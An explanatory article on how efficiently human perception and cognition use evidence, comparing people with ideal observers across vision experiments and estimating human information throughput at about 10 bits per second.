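# How Efficiently Human Minds Use Evidence, and How Much Better They Could Do on the Same Hardware

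## What it means to use evidence efficiently

People see, remember and reason with only part of the information available to them. A radiologist may overlook a tumour in plain view, and an investor reading a company's accounts may give most weight to the wrong line. Since the 1940s, researchers have tried to measure these losses by comparing people's performance with the calculated performance of a reasoner that makes the best possible use of the same information. The result, expressed as a percentage, is the person's efficiency at the task. The comparison also raises the question of how much of the shortfall a mind could make up without a bigger or faster brain.

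### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

An observation is evidence when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a bag holds eight ordinary coins and one trick coin with heads on both sides. Someone pulls out a coin without looking at it and tosses it. Before the toss, the odds that it is the trick coin are 1 to 8. These odds express the prior, which is how probable a hypothesis is before anyone considers the evidence at hand.

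The coin lands heads. A trick coin always does that and an ordinary coin does it half the time, so heads is twice as probable under the one hypothesis as under the other. That factor of two is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the theorem that says how probabilities should change with evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One head moves the odds in favour of the trick coin from 1:8 to 1:4. A second head moves them to 1:2, a third makes them even, and a fourth moves them to 2:1. A single tail would rule out the trick coin, because it cannot land tails and the likelihood ratio is then zero.

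Researchers often take logarithms so that they can add instead of multiply. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so three bits are enough to pick one drawer out of eight. Each head in the example carries one bit, and three heads cancel the three bits by which the prior favoured an ordinary coin. Bits from independent observations add up, so we can measure the fraction of the evidence that someone uses. Someone who looks away on every second toss in a run of six heads collects only three of the six bits, and puts the odds at even when they should be 8 to 1 against an ordinary coin.

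Turning odds into a decision requires a rule. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) gives the one that produces the fewest errors when choosing between two categories, which is to choose the rarer category only when the likelihood ratio in its favour exceeds the odds against it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the common category is 44 times as frequent as the rare one, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 44 before the rare one is the better choice. In the coin example the threshold is eight, and the fourth head takes the likelihood ratio above it.

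### The ideal observer

An ideal observer is a hypothetical reasoner that applies this rule without error and makes the best possible use of all the information a task supplies. To build one, Geisler and colleagues list the possible states of the world, the possible responses, and the value of each response in each state. They then work out how probable every input is in every state. Given an input, the ideal observer uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each state and gives the response with the highest expected value. It usually has no settings that a researcher could adjust to make it resemble a person.

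Even an ideal observer makes mistakes. In an experiment by Legge, Gu and Luebker (1989), reported in *Efficiency of graphical perception*, a computer drew numbers from two overlapping bell curves whose averages were one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) apart. People had to decide which numbers came from the curve with the higher average. With one number from each curve, the best strategy is to pick the larger, but this succeeds only about 76 percent of the time because the lower curve sometimes produces the larger number.

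Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, treat ideal performance as a strict upper bound and concede that it is often a bad model of how people behave. Researchers rarely use it as a model of behavior and are more interested in how far people fall short of it. Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, point out that researchers can measure efficiency only where something limits the ideal observer too, so they covered their pictures in random speckle.

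### The efficiency formula

Comparing a person with the ideal by the percentage of right answers can mislead. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people, here called Ann and Ben, study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from among 25 new ones. Ann recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 percent of the new ones. Ben recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. Ann gets 84 percent of her answers right and Ben 74 percent, yet their memories are equally good. Ben scores lower because he is readier to say he knows a face.

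D measures how accurately an observer tells two cases apart (the technical literature usually writes it d′). It is the distance between the typical impressions the two cases make, divided by the standard deviation of the random variation in those impressions. An observer with a D of zero is guessing. Ann and Ben both have a D of 2.

Efficiency is the person's D over the ideal observer's D, squared:

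E = (D_observed / D_ideal)²

The square is there because D_ideal grows with the square root of the amount of evidence. When Legge and colleagues showed several numbers from each curve, the best strategy was to average each set and pick the higher average. The random spread of an average shrinks with the square root of how many numbers go into it, so halving the spread takes four times as many numbers. With the curves one standard deviation apart, D_ideal is therefore √N, where N is the count of numbers from each curve.

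Suppose N is 16, which gives the ideal observer a D of 4, and a person has a D of 2. An ideal observer with only four numbers from each curve would have a D of √4, which is also 2. The person therefore does only as well with sixteen numbers as the ideal observer does with four, so the person's efficiency is (2/4)², or 25 percent.

The difference looks much smaller when measured as the percentage of correct answers. By the standard conversion for this kind of task, a D of 4 means 99.8 percent correct and a D of 2 means 92 percent. Someone who scores 92 percent may therefore be wasting three quarters of the evidence, while someone who scores 76 percent wastes none if the ideal observer scores the same. Counting samples this way assumes that they are independent and equally informative. For example, two newspapers that copied the same wire report don't count as two pieces of evidence.

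A person with an efficiency of 25 percent may have looked at only a quarter of the numbers, or may have taken in all of them and blurred them with internal noise, the random variation inside an observer that makes responses to identical evidence differ. Tjan and colleagues describe a method for telling the two apart, which they take from the vision scientists Burgess and Barlow. The experimenter adds more and more speckle to a picture and measures how strong the picture has to be, in energy, before people can recognise it. The energy needed rises with the speckle in roughly a straight line, both for people and for the ideal observer. Skipping part of the evidence makes a person's line steeper than the ideal one, while internal noise means they need a fairly strong picture even when the experimenter has added no speckle. The distinction matters for improvement because people might learn to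 look at what they have been skipping, but practice may not reduce noise in the nerves.

### From statistics to perception

Efficiency was first used to compare formulas. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined the efficiency of a statistic as the proportion of the available relevant information that it uses. He compared two formulas for the spread of a set of measurements. Both give the right answer in the long run, but one needs 14 percent more observations to match the one that squares the errors. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, explained that a method uses 50 percent of the information if it needs 2000 observations to match what the best method does with 1000. The same definition applies when a person takes the place of the less efficient method. An ideal observer reasons from evidence back to the probability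 of a hypothesis, although Fisher himself held that such reasoning was "founded upon an error".

Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall applied efficiency to observers in a 1958 paper in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, defining it as the squared ratio above. Half a century later, Gold and colleagues found the method still in use, essentially unchanged. The vision scientist Horace Barlow applied similar reasoning to light, notably in *A method of determining the over-all quantum efficiency of visual discriminations* (1962). Barlow's quantum efficiency is the smallest fraction of the light entering the eye that could account for the observer's performance. *The quantum efficiency of vision* (1991) notes that this is close to Fisher's definition.

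By 1980 Barlow had a larger question. Perception is stable and reliable, he observed in *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980). That might be because its mechanisms are too crude to react to chance patterns, or because some statistical censor blocks unreliable messages from the senses. Efficiency can decide the matter, since a crude mechanism would throw most of the evidence away. (Measured visual efficiencies run from a few percent to more than half, depending on the task.)

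### Efficient compared with what?

All these figures measure performance against an observer with unlimited capacity to calculate. Two other standards are in use, and the same performance can look poor by one standard and excellent by another.

The strictest standard is ideal performance with unlimited computation. It is easy to meet when averaging sixteen numbers, but no physical system could meet it for some other tasks. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian observe that a chess program can be guaranteed to find the right move eventually and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme for predicting any sequence of observations, is the extreme case of this standard.

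Often nobody can specify the ideal use of evidence. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, warns that the information in a real scene depends on how probable each possible scene was beforehand. Experimenters control those probabilities in a simple laboratory task, but no one knows them for a street. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, argues more broadly that formal models of rationality cover only narrow, well-defined domains and largely fail to capture everyday reasoning, with its analogies and background knowledge.

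A more forgiving standard is the best that a system with the brain's resources could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 call for a notion of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. Russell and Subramanian made this idea precise. They separate an agent's architecture, the machinery that runs programs, from the program it runs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would make the same architecture perform better. In *Resource-rational analysis*, a study of whether human thought comes near this standard, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) stress that the standard is attainable by definition, because it considers only programs that a brain could run.

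That program is hard to identify because nobody has a list of the programs a brain could run. A partial solution is to add limits to the ideal observer one at a time. Gold and colleagues give the example of the eye's cornea and lens. Researchers measure how these filter the image, build the same filtering into an otherwise ideal observer, and compare people with that observer. If people's efficiency is higher relative to this observer than to the original one, the optics accounted for part of the loss.

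The last standard is the best performance that any existing person or machine has achieved. We can apply it without a theory, using only a record of results. The record proves that this level of performance is possible, but doesn't show how much better performance could be. If a person achieved it unaided, then at least one brain can perform that well. A machine may have used far more computation than a brain has, in which case its record doesn't show what a brain could do.

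A person who scores low against the unlimited ideal may still score high against the best a brain could do. If the sixteen numbers from each curve were flashed up as printed columns, a person might have time to read only four in each. Averaging those four perfectly would give an efficiency of 25 percent against the unlimited ideal, but 100 percent against the reader's own resources, because nothing better was possible at that reading speed. Legge and colleagues found a similar pattern with tables of numbers, where their subjects seemed to take in a small part of the table and use that part almost flawlessly.

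Shortcuts raise the same issue. Taking the median of a large sample instead of the mean keeps about 64 percent of the information, and that loss may be acceptable if it avoids having to compute a sum. Fisher thought inefficient statistics were legitimate for many purposes, since a rough answer is often accurate enough. Philosophers disagree about how much an agent's limited resources should count, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. The dispute is less of a problem for measurement than one might expect, provided that anyone who quotes a score also names the standard.

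### Two kinds of headroom

Headroom is the distance between present performance and the best attainable under stated constraints, so it too depends on what one holds fixed.

Same-brain headroom is how much an existing brain could improve through training, methods and simple tools. The reader of the flashing columns might learn to take in six numbers at a glance instead of four, which would raise efficiency from 25 to 37.5 percent. Or the reader might ask to see the numbers as dots on a graph, since subjects in the 1989 experiment extracted far more information from that format.

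Same-computation headroom is how much better a mind could do if it were organised differently but had no more computing power than a brain. Comparing the two columns takes thirty additions and one comparison, a tiny fraction of the computation a brain uses to see the page. A mind that could pass the figures straight to an adding routine would come close to 100 percent and stay well within the brain's computing power.

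Training rearranges a brain without adding to its computing power, so the improvement possible with the same computing power must be at least as large as the improvement training can deliver. Tools are a slight exception, since a notepad adds memory. People could therefore be close to the limit of what practice will give them but far from the limit of what the same amount of computation allows.

Neither kind of headroom includes gains from faster or larger brains, or from machines with more computing power than a brain. If a system running in a large data centre reads scans better than every radiologist, then the scans held more information than the radiologists got out of them, so the radiologists fell short of the unlimited ideal. But the system's performance doesn't show whether a brain's worth of computation would have been enough to extract that extra information.

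## How much of the evidence in an image people use

Vision is well suited to measuring efficiency because the experimenter makes the image and so knows how much evidence it contains. Practised observers' efficiency has ranged from below 2 percent to about 70 percent on tasks that all sound easy. Much of this variation comes from how people gather the evidence, as an experiment on reading graphs shows.

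### Comparing two sets of values at a glance

Legge and colleagues, whose bell-curve task is described above, tested two highly practised observers. On each trial a computer drew between 1 and 20 values from each of two curves and displayed the two sets side by side for 0.3 or 1 second. A pattern of Xs then covered the screen so that the observers could not keep reading from an afterimage. In one series the observers compared averages, as in the earlier example. In another the curves had equal averages but one had twice the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the observers had to pick the more variable set.

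The values appeared in three formats. In a scatterplot, each value set the height of a symbol. In a brightness display, each value was shown as a bar, with brighter bars for larger values. In a table, each value was a printed number, drawn from distributions centred on 45 and 55.

With scatterplots, efficiency was about 60 percent for both averages and variances. With ten values in each set, D_ideal is √10, or 3.16. A person who is 60 percent efficient has a D of √0.6 × 3.16, or 2.45, which is √6. The person therefore does as well as an ideal observer who saw only six of the ten dots in each set.

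Efficiency was much lower with tables. When one of the observers saw ten numbers from each curve for 0.3 seconds, efficiency at comparing averages was 16 percent, equivalent to using 1.6 numbers from each column perfectly. With a full second, it rose to 34 percent. With the brightness bars, efficiency in 0.3 seconds was 19 percent for averages and 39 percent for variances.

Legge and colleagues concluded that people lose efficiency when they combine the values, at a stage after seeing them. When each set held a single value, one observer's efficiency was close to 100 percent, so the displays were easy enough to see. Two people with severe visual impairments, one of them with an acuity of 20/1000, also did about as well with scatterplots as people with normal sight. The figures for brightness are less secure, because efficiency fell from about 40 percent to 13 percent when the experimenters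 brought the two average brightnesses close together.

### Reading one value at a time or all at once

Imagine someone who reads values one by one at a fixed rate r, uses each of them perfectly, and stops when the display disappears. In a viewing time T this person reads rT values from each set and has a D of √(rT). The ideal observer uses all N values and has a D of √N. Dividing and squaring gives

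E = rT / N

With this serial processing, doubling the number of values halves the person's efficiency, and doubling the viewing time doubles it, up to 100 percent. In parallel processing, a person takes in the whole display at once and loses a constant share of it, so efficiency doesn't depend on the number of values or the viewing time.

When efficiency is plotted against the number of values on logarithmic scales, the slope is −1 for the serial reader and 0 for the parallel one. For tables of numbers, the two observers had slopes of −0.79 and −0.90 when comparing averages. At a slope of −0.90, doubling the length of the columns multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power −0.90, or 0.54. For scatterplots the slopes were −0.23 and −0.36, so doubling the number of values reduced efficiency by only 15 to 22 percent. Extra viewing time helped a good deal with numbers but hardly at all with scatterplots.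 People read tables more or less serially and take in scatterplots in something close to a single step, with brightness bars falling in between.

Sorting the values also raised efficiency at comparing variances from 21 percent to 40 percent in tables shown for one second, but it had no consistent effect in scatterplots. Sorting doesn't help an ideal observer, who uses every value anyway, but it makes the largest and smallest values easier to find for someone reading them one at a time.

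An observer can judge a scatterplot efficiently from only a few of its dots, so the 60 percent efficiency for scatterplots doesn't mean that people used 60 percent of the dots. Legge and colleagues simulated an observer who judges variance only from the distance between the highest and lowest dots. This method is 85 percent efficient with 11 dots, because every other dot must lie between those two. It does relatively worse with many more or many fewer dots. The two human observers were also most efficient at around ten dots, and the researchers suspect that these people relied heavily on the highest and lowest dots.

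### Separating unused evidence from internal noise

The external-noise method described earlier separates unused evidence from internal noise by measuring how much signal energy an observer needs at different levels of added noise. Tjan and colleagues treat a person as an ideal observer who sits behind a noisy channel and receives only a share J of the evidence. In that case

energy needed by the ideal observer = k × external noise

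energy needed by the person = (k / J) × (external noise + internal noise)

where k depends on the task and on the accuracy required. Internal noise here means the amount of external noise that would do the same harm.

Suppose k is 10, and a person needs 60 units of energy when the external noise is 1 and 120 units when it is 4. The person's line rises by 20 units for each unit of noise, twice as steeply as the ideal line, so J is 50 percent. If the line is extended backwards, it reaches zero at a noise of −2, so the internal noise is 2. Overall efficiency, the ideal observer's energy divided by the person's, is 10/60, or 17 percent, at the lower noise and 40/120, or 33 percent, at the higher. It approaches 50 percent as the experimenter adds more noise, because the internal noise matters less. The same person can therefore have different overall efficiencies in two experiments that differ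 only in how noisy the images are.

Legge and colleagues applied the method to their graphs, with the spread of the curves serving as the external noise. They showed five values from each curve for 0.3 seconds and narrowed the difference between the averages until observers were right 75 percent of the time. The ideal line had a slope of 0.18. With tables of numbers, the observers' slopes were 0.98 and 1.13, so they used 18 and 16 percent of the evidence, equivalent to slightly less than one of the five numbers in each column. Their lines passed close to zero, so internal noise contributed almost nothing. For scatterplots, the lines were close to ideal in both slope and intercept. Internal noise was substantial only for the brightness bars, perhaps because the nervous system registers contrast with limited precision.

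Unused evidence is also the main loss in the harder tasks below, so improvement may be possible. But most of these observers had already practised a great deal, so more of the same practice would probably not have brought them much closer to the ideal.

### From faint stripes to solid objects

The highest figure comes from a 1981 experiment by Burgess and colleagues in which people had to detect a small patch of faint stripes. Tjan and colleagues estimate that people used around 70 percent of the evidence, not counting any loss to internal noise.

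Horace Barlow and his co-authors measured how efficiently people judge patterns of random dots. According to Legge and colleagues, Barlow (1978) found an efficiency of about 50 percent for telling apart patterns of different density. Barlow and Reeves (1979) found 25 percent for detecting mirror symmetry. A year later, in *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions*, Barlow gave a figure of up to 50 percent for symmetry, which was evidence against the idea that perception is stable only because it is crude. In *The statistical efficiency for detecting sinusoidal modulation of average dot density*, van Meeteren and Barlow (1981) made the density of dots rise and fall across the image to form bars. People detected a single bar with an efficiency of up to 50 percent, but efficiency dropped as the number of bars increased.

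Depth perception can be far less efficient. Harris and Parker, in *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms*, showed each eye a slightly different pattern of dots, so that one part seemed to stand out in front of the rest. The depth of each dot also varied randomly, so people had to average over many dots to locate the step in depth. Efficiency was about 20 percent with fewer than 30 dots and fell to 2 percent or less as the number of dots grew.

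Tjan and colleagues tested a task closer to everyday seeing. On each trial, a wedge, cone, cylinder or pyramid appeared in visual noise for one second, from one of eight viewpoints, and the observer pressed a button to identify it. The observers were two of the researchers, who had practised at length and handled cardboard models of the objects. The ideal observer compared each noisy image with stored copies of all 32 possible pictures and added up the evidence for each object across its eight views. The two researchers' efficiency averaged 3 percent for line drawings and shaded objects, 5 percent for large silhouettes and 8 percent for small ones. They identified letters of the alphabet with an efficiency of 12 to 16 percent.

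In *Oriented texture detection* (Or and Elder, 2011), three observers saw 200 pairs of dots for about a sixth of a second and had to say whether some of the pairs lined up in a given direction. They needed eight times as many aligned pairs as the ideal observer. D grows roughly in proportion to the number of aligned pairs, so their efficiency was about (1/8)², or 1.6 percent.

| Task | Study | Efficiency |
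|---|---|---|
| Detecting a faint patch of stripes | Burgess and colleagues (1981) | about 70% (internal noise excluded) |
| Comparing two scatterplots | Legge and colleagues | about 60% |
| Telling apart patterns of different dot density | Barlow (1978) | about 50% |
| Detecting bars of denser dots | Van Meeteren and Barlow | up to 50% for one bar, less for several |
| Detecting mirror symmetry | Barlow and Reeves (1979) | 25% (up to 50% in Barlow's 1980 paper) |
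| Comparing the averages of two columns of ten numbers in 0.3 seconds | Legge and colleagues | 16% |
| Naming a letter in noise | Tjan and colleagues | 12–16% |
| Seeing a step in depth | Harris and Parker | about 20% with few dots, 2% or less with many |
| Naming a solid object in noise | Tjan and colleagues | 3–8% |
| Detecting aligned pairs of dots | Or and Elder | about 1.6% |

### Why the figures differ so much

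Some of the lowest scores occur because a display contains far more information than people can gather. A viewer who could use only six dots would have an efficiency of 20 percent with 30 dots on the screen and 2 percent with 300. A fixed limit would produce a fall much like the one that Harris and Parker measured. Object size has a similar effect. The small silhouettes in the object experiment were copies of the large ones at a third of the width, and the two sizes were about equally informative to the ideal observer. People were nearly twice as efficient with the small ones, apparently because they are poor at combining information across a wide area.

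People hardly use some other evidence at all, such as an object's exact position. The objects always appeared at the same place on the screen, and the ideal observer used this fact. When Tjan and colleagues moved small silhouettes among up to 1000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice as much signal energy, while people needed no more than before. People's efficiency therefore doubled although they performed no better, so they had evidently never used the exact position. Ignoring it is hardly a defect outside the laboratory, because what an object is doesn't depend on where it is.

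People also concentrate on some parts of an image at the expense of others. They were more efficient at recognising silhouettes than at merely detecting them, contrary to what one might expect. For large silhouettes, efficiency was 4.5 percent for recognition and 1.5 percent for detection. Tjan and colleagues explain how this can happen with an imaginary eye that can sample only one point of an image. When it has to tell a white square of 100 points from an identical square with one black corner, only the corner matters, so its efficiency is 100 percent if it samples that point. When it has to detect the white square against a dark background, all 100 points are informative but it can use only one, so its efficiency is about 1 percent. Human vision similarly seems to pick out features that help with recognition, such as edges and corners.

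Most of the loss in object recognition is still not fully explained. Tjan and colleagues ruled out internal noise, and a simulated observer who considered only the best-matching view of each object, instead of adding up all eight, still reached 95 percent. Familiarity helps only modestly. They cite a finding that adults can read letters at a contrast about 1.4 times lower than second-graders can, which makes adults roughly twice as efficient. Their best remaining guess is that people are inefficient at detecting the edges and other small features they use to recognise objects.

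Or and Elder explained more of their much larger gap. When they replaced each pair of dots with a short line, so that people no longer had to work out which dots went together, people's thresholds fell by a factor of 1.8. The ideal observer did no better with lines than with dots. People also see less well away from the centre of their gaze, and a sixth of a second is too short to move the eyes. Building that weakness into the ideal observer raised its thresholds by a factor of 2.9. Imprecision in judging the angle of each pair added only 8 percent. Once Or and Elder had allowed for all of this, people's thresholds were 58 percent above the model's, which corresponds to an efficiency of about 40 percent. Measured against an ideal observer without these limits, the same performance has an efficiency of 1.6 percent.

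### The dispute over optimal perception

These scores are low, yet many papers describe perception as nearly optimal. Much of this work is about how people combine cues, the separate pieces of information that bear on a judgement. In an experiment by Ernst and Banks (2002), people judged the height of a block by sight, by touch, or by both. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. If sight has a variance of 1 and touch a variance of 4, sight should get four fifths of the weight, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone. People's judgements came close to following this rule.

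The result is compatible with an efficiency of a few percent at naming objects, because the two are measured against different standards. The cue experiment measures how reliable sight and touch each are in the person being tested, then tests whether that person combines them well. Its benchmark therefore already accounts for any evidence lost within either sense.

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, argued against the claim that perception is generally optimal. They reviewed eight kinds of task and found departures from the ideal in all of them. People are often suboptimal even at combining cues. In some studies they trusted one sense more than its reliability justified, and in others they did no better with two cues than with one. When one of two images is more common, people usually favour it too little. They also tend to spend too long on each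 decision when they have a fixed time to make as many correct ones as possible. Rahnev and Denison also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged which way a pattern tilted. They looked at each session separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in a group average. In 57 of 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer.

Rahnev and Denison nevertheless don't want researchers to switch to calling people suboptimal. Whether a decision is optimal depends on what one assumes about the information in the observer's head, the observer's priors, the costs of different mistakes, and the rule for choosing. Someone who shuts their eyes and guesses, for example, is following the best rule for the information they have. A mathematical theorem also shows that every decision rule is optimal under some prior. Rahnev and Denison would rather have researchers build models of what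 observers do, test every part of those models, and work towards one model that covers many tasks.

One of their examples is that moving objects seem slower than they are when contrast is low. A popular explanation is that the visual system expects most things to move slowly and relies on that expectation when the evidence is poor, which would make the illusion a sensible inference. But later experiments showed that fast objects at low contrast can seem faster than they are, which this explanation doesn't predict. Researchers would have missed this if they had stopped after showing that the illusion could be optimal.

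Stocker, in *Credo for optimality*, replied that it would be "rather foolish" to give up a successful hypothesis because some early models were too simple. He distinguishes an ideal observer, limited only by the information in the task, from an optimal observer, which also has the brain's internal limits. He thinks it is too early to say whether perception is optimal, because nobody has yet mapped those limits. In his own field, people's judgements of angle often err away from the most common angles, but a standard Bayesian model predicts errors towards them. Stocker and Xue-Xin Wei added the assumption that the brain has limited capacity for representing angles and uses it efficiently. In that model, the errors are optimal, and the work led to a new law relating their size to the smallest difference people can detect.

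Other commentators objected that the standard benchmark is wrong for a brain because it assumes that noise enters only when the senses register the image. Moran and Tsetsos showed that the best strategy changes if noise also enters while the brain is processing the evidence. Shimansky and Dounskaia argued that apparent errors may be worth making, given the effort needed to avoid them.

Rahnev and Denison answered that if the standard assumptions are invalid, the experiments that found optimal behaviour under those assumptions prove nothing either. They accept that assuming optimality can be a useful way to generate hypotheses, and they count Stocker's work among the good examples. But because one can always find some limit or cost that makes a given behaviour optimal, they insist on separate evidence that it is real.

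That seems right, but it does little to undermine the efficiency figures. Someone who names objects with 5 percent efficiency leaves most of the evidence unused, whether or not using it would have been worth the effort. Rahnev and Denison themselves think comparison with an ideal is very helpful within a specific model. It is harder to determine how much of the loss a brain could have avoided.

Wyart (2019), in *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability*, suggests showing people the same evidence twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This test doesn't require settling what is optimal. Mistakes that recur have a cause that a good enough model could predict, such as a habit of ignoring part of the image, while mistakes that don't recur reflect noise that no model could predict. Wyart says researchers rarely measure this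 consistency.

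## How much information people can take in and act on each second

The figures so far describe how well people use a single image. Outside the laboratory, evidence keeps arriving, and someone may use each piece they take in well but still take in very few. The observers who had a second or less to read tables of numbers ran into this limit.

Using measurements from most of a century, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, moving or memorising. They estimate that the eye takes in a hundred million times as much per second.

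### Counting the bits in behaviour

The information in an action depends on what else the person might have done. When some actions are likelier than others, the average number of bits per action is the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each action. A choice between two equally likely keys carries one bit, while a choice in which one key is right nine times out of ten carries only 0.47. An action that an onlooker could have predicted with certainty carries nothing.

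Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, because measuring movements more and more finely would increase the information rate without limit. A typist who strikes a key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 produces the same text, so they treat that variation as noise.

An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A letter picked at random from the alphabet would carry 4.7 bits. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce something like 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which also corresponds to about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Typists rely on the predictability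 of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Most people also type much more slowly than an expert. The average in a large typing study was 51 words a minute, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*. At one bit per character, that is about 4 bits per second.

Blindfolded cube-solving suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit on a typist's speed. Competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube first and turn it only after putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder finished in 12.78 seconds and spent about 5.5 of them looking, which gives 65/5.5, or about 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning, whereas turning should take far longer if slow hands were the main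 obstacle.

Memory contests give similar rates. A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised the order of a pack in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. The record holder had to remember it until recall began, five minutes after the pack first appeared. Another champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister's estimates run from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

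| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Placing pieces in Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Memorising a scrambled cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
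| Recognising briefly shown objects | 30–50 |

The highest figures are the least secure. The speech figure still includes much of the redundancy in language. The object figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most of them could name two. If each name is one of a thousand possibilities, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But people could keep working out what they had seen after the half second was over. The Tetris figure looks too low, because Zheng and Meister allow for 36 possible placements and three to four pieces a second, which comes to between 15 and 21 bits per second. They consider their estimates accurate to within a factor of two, and even several errors of that size would leave human behaviour in the tens of bits per second.

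### One decision at a time

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, a pattern now known as Hick's law. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment the next year with the choices expressed in bits, and the relation became a straight line:

reaction time = a + b × H

Here H is the information in the choice in bits, a is the time needed to see the light and move a finger, regardless of the choice, and b is the extra time for each bit. At 5 bits per second, b is 0.2 seconds, so going from two lamps to eight, which adds two bits, takes about 0.4 seconds longer.

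Paul Fitts found much the same for movement in 1954. He measured the difficulty of reaching a target of width W at a distance D as log₂(2D/W) bits. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits, so a person who moves at 10 bits per second needs 0.4 seconds to reach it. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit.

Both results suggested that people process information at a fixed rate however hard the task is. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found otherwise when they had 11 people follow a moving target with a joystick. Most people took about a quarter of a second to respond to what they saw. Lam and Zénon used this delay to separate corrections people made after seeing the target move from movements based on prediction. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, with the lowest rates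 for the most predictable targets. People seem to put in effort where it improves their performance, so a low rate may simply mean that the task required little.

The limit is stricter when two tasks compete. If a person has to respond to a tone and, a moment later, to a light, the response to the light is delayed. This delay is called the psychological refractory period, and a common explanation is that both tasks depend on a single decision-making stage that handles one decision at a time. Suppose each decision takes 0.2 seconds and the light comes on 0.05 seconds after the tone. The decision about the light then has to wait 0.15 seconds, even though the eye has already registered the light.

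People can also keep only a few things in mind while they decide. George Miller's 1956 paper put the limit at seven items, plus or minus two. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. The items are chunks, units the person already knows, so the limit isn't a fixed number of bits. Seven random digits hold 23 bits, while four unrelated words from a list of a thousand hold 40. People who train themselves to pack several digits into a chunk can remember far longer strings.

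In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the limit on cognitive control, the ability to select information and direct it towards a goal. Thirty adults saw one, three or five arrows for 0.25 to 2 seconds and had to say which way most of the arrows pointed. With five arrows split three to two, people were right 56 percent of the time after the shortest exposure and 75 percent after the longest.

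The researchers assumed that people check random groups of arrows until they find a group that all point the same way. With a three-to-two split, only one group of three in ten will do, so the search takes 30 arrows on average. The model that best fitted people's accuracy had them checking about 11 arrows a second. (It got one detail wrong, predicting that a four-to-one split would be harder than two-to-one when people in fact found it easier.)

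Wu and colleagues report this capacity as 3.45 bits per second, or roughly 3 to 4, but that number is the base-2 logarithm of 11 arrows per second. Checking arrows twice as fast would therefore raise someone's score only to 4.45, whereas a typist who doubled in speed would go from 10 bits per second to 20. The result is evidence that people search slowly when cues conflict, but it doesn't show that the mind's controller runs at a third of a typist's speed.

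### A hundred million to one

Zheng and Meister base the sensory side of their comparison on cones, the light-sensitive cells for daytime vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by about 1 millivolt, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels. It can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives each cone a capacity of about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of 1.6 billion. Dividing a billion bits per second by ten gives a ratio of 10⁸, which Zheng and Meister think may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

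The ratio depends heavily on where one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which can fire about 50 times a second under strong stimulation and transmit about 2 bits each time. The nerve therefore carries at most 100 million bits per second, which lowers the ratio to 10⁷. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a lower estimate for the retina's output, about 10 million bits per second, which would lower the ratio to 10⁶.

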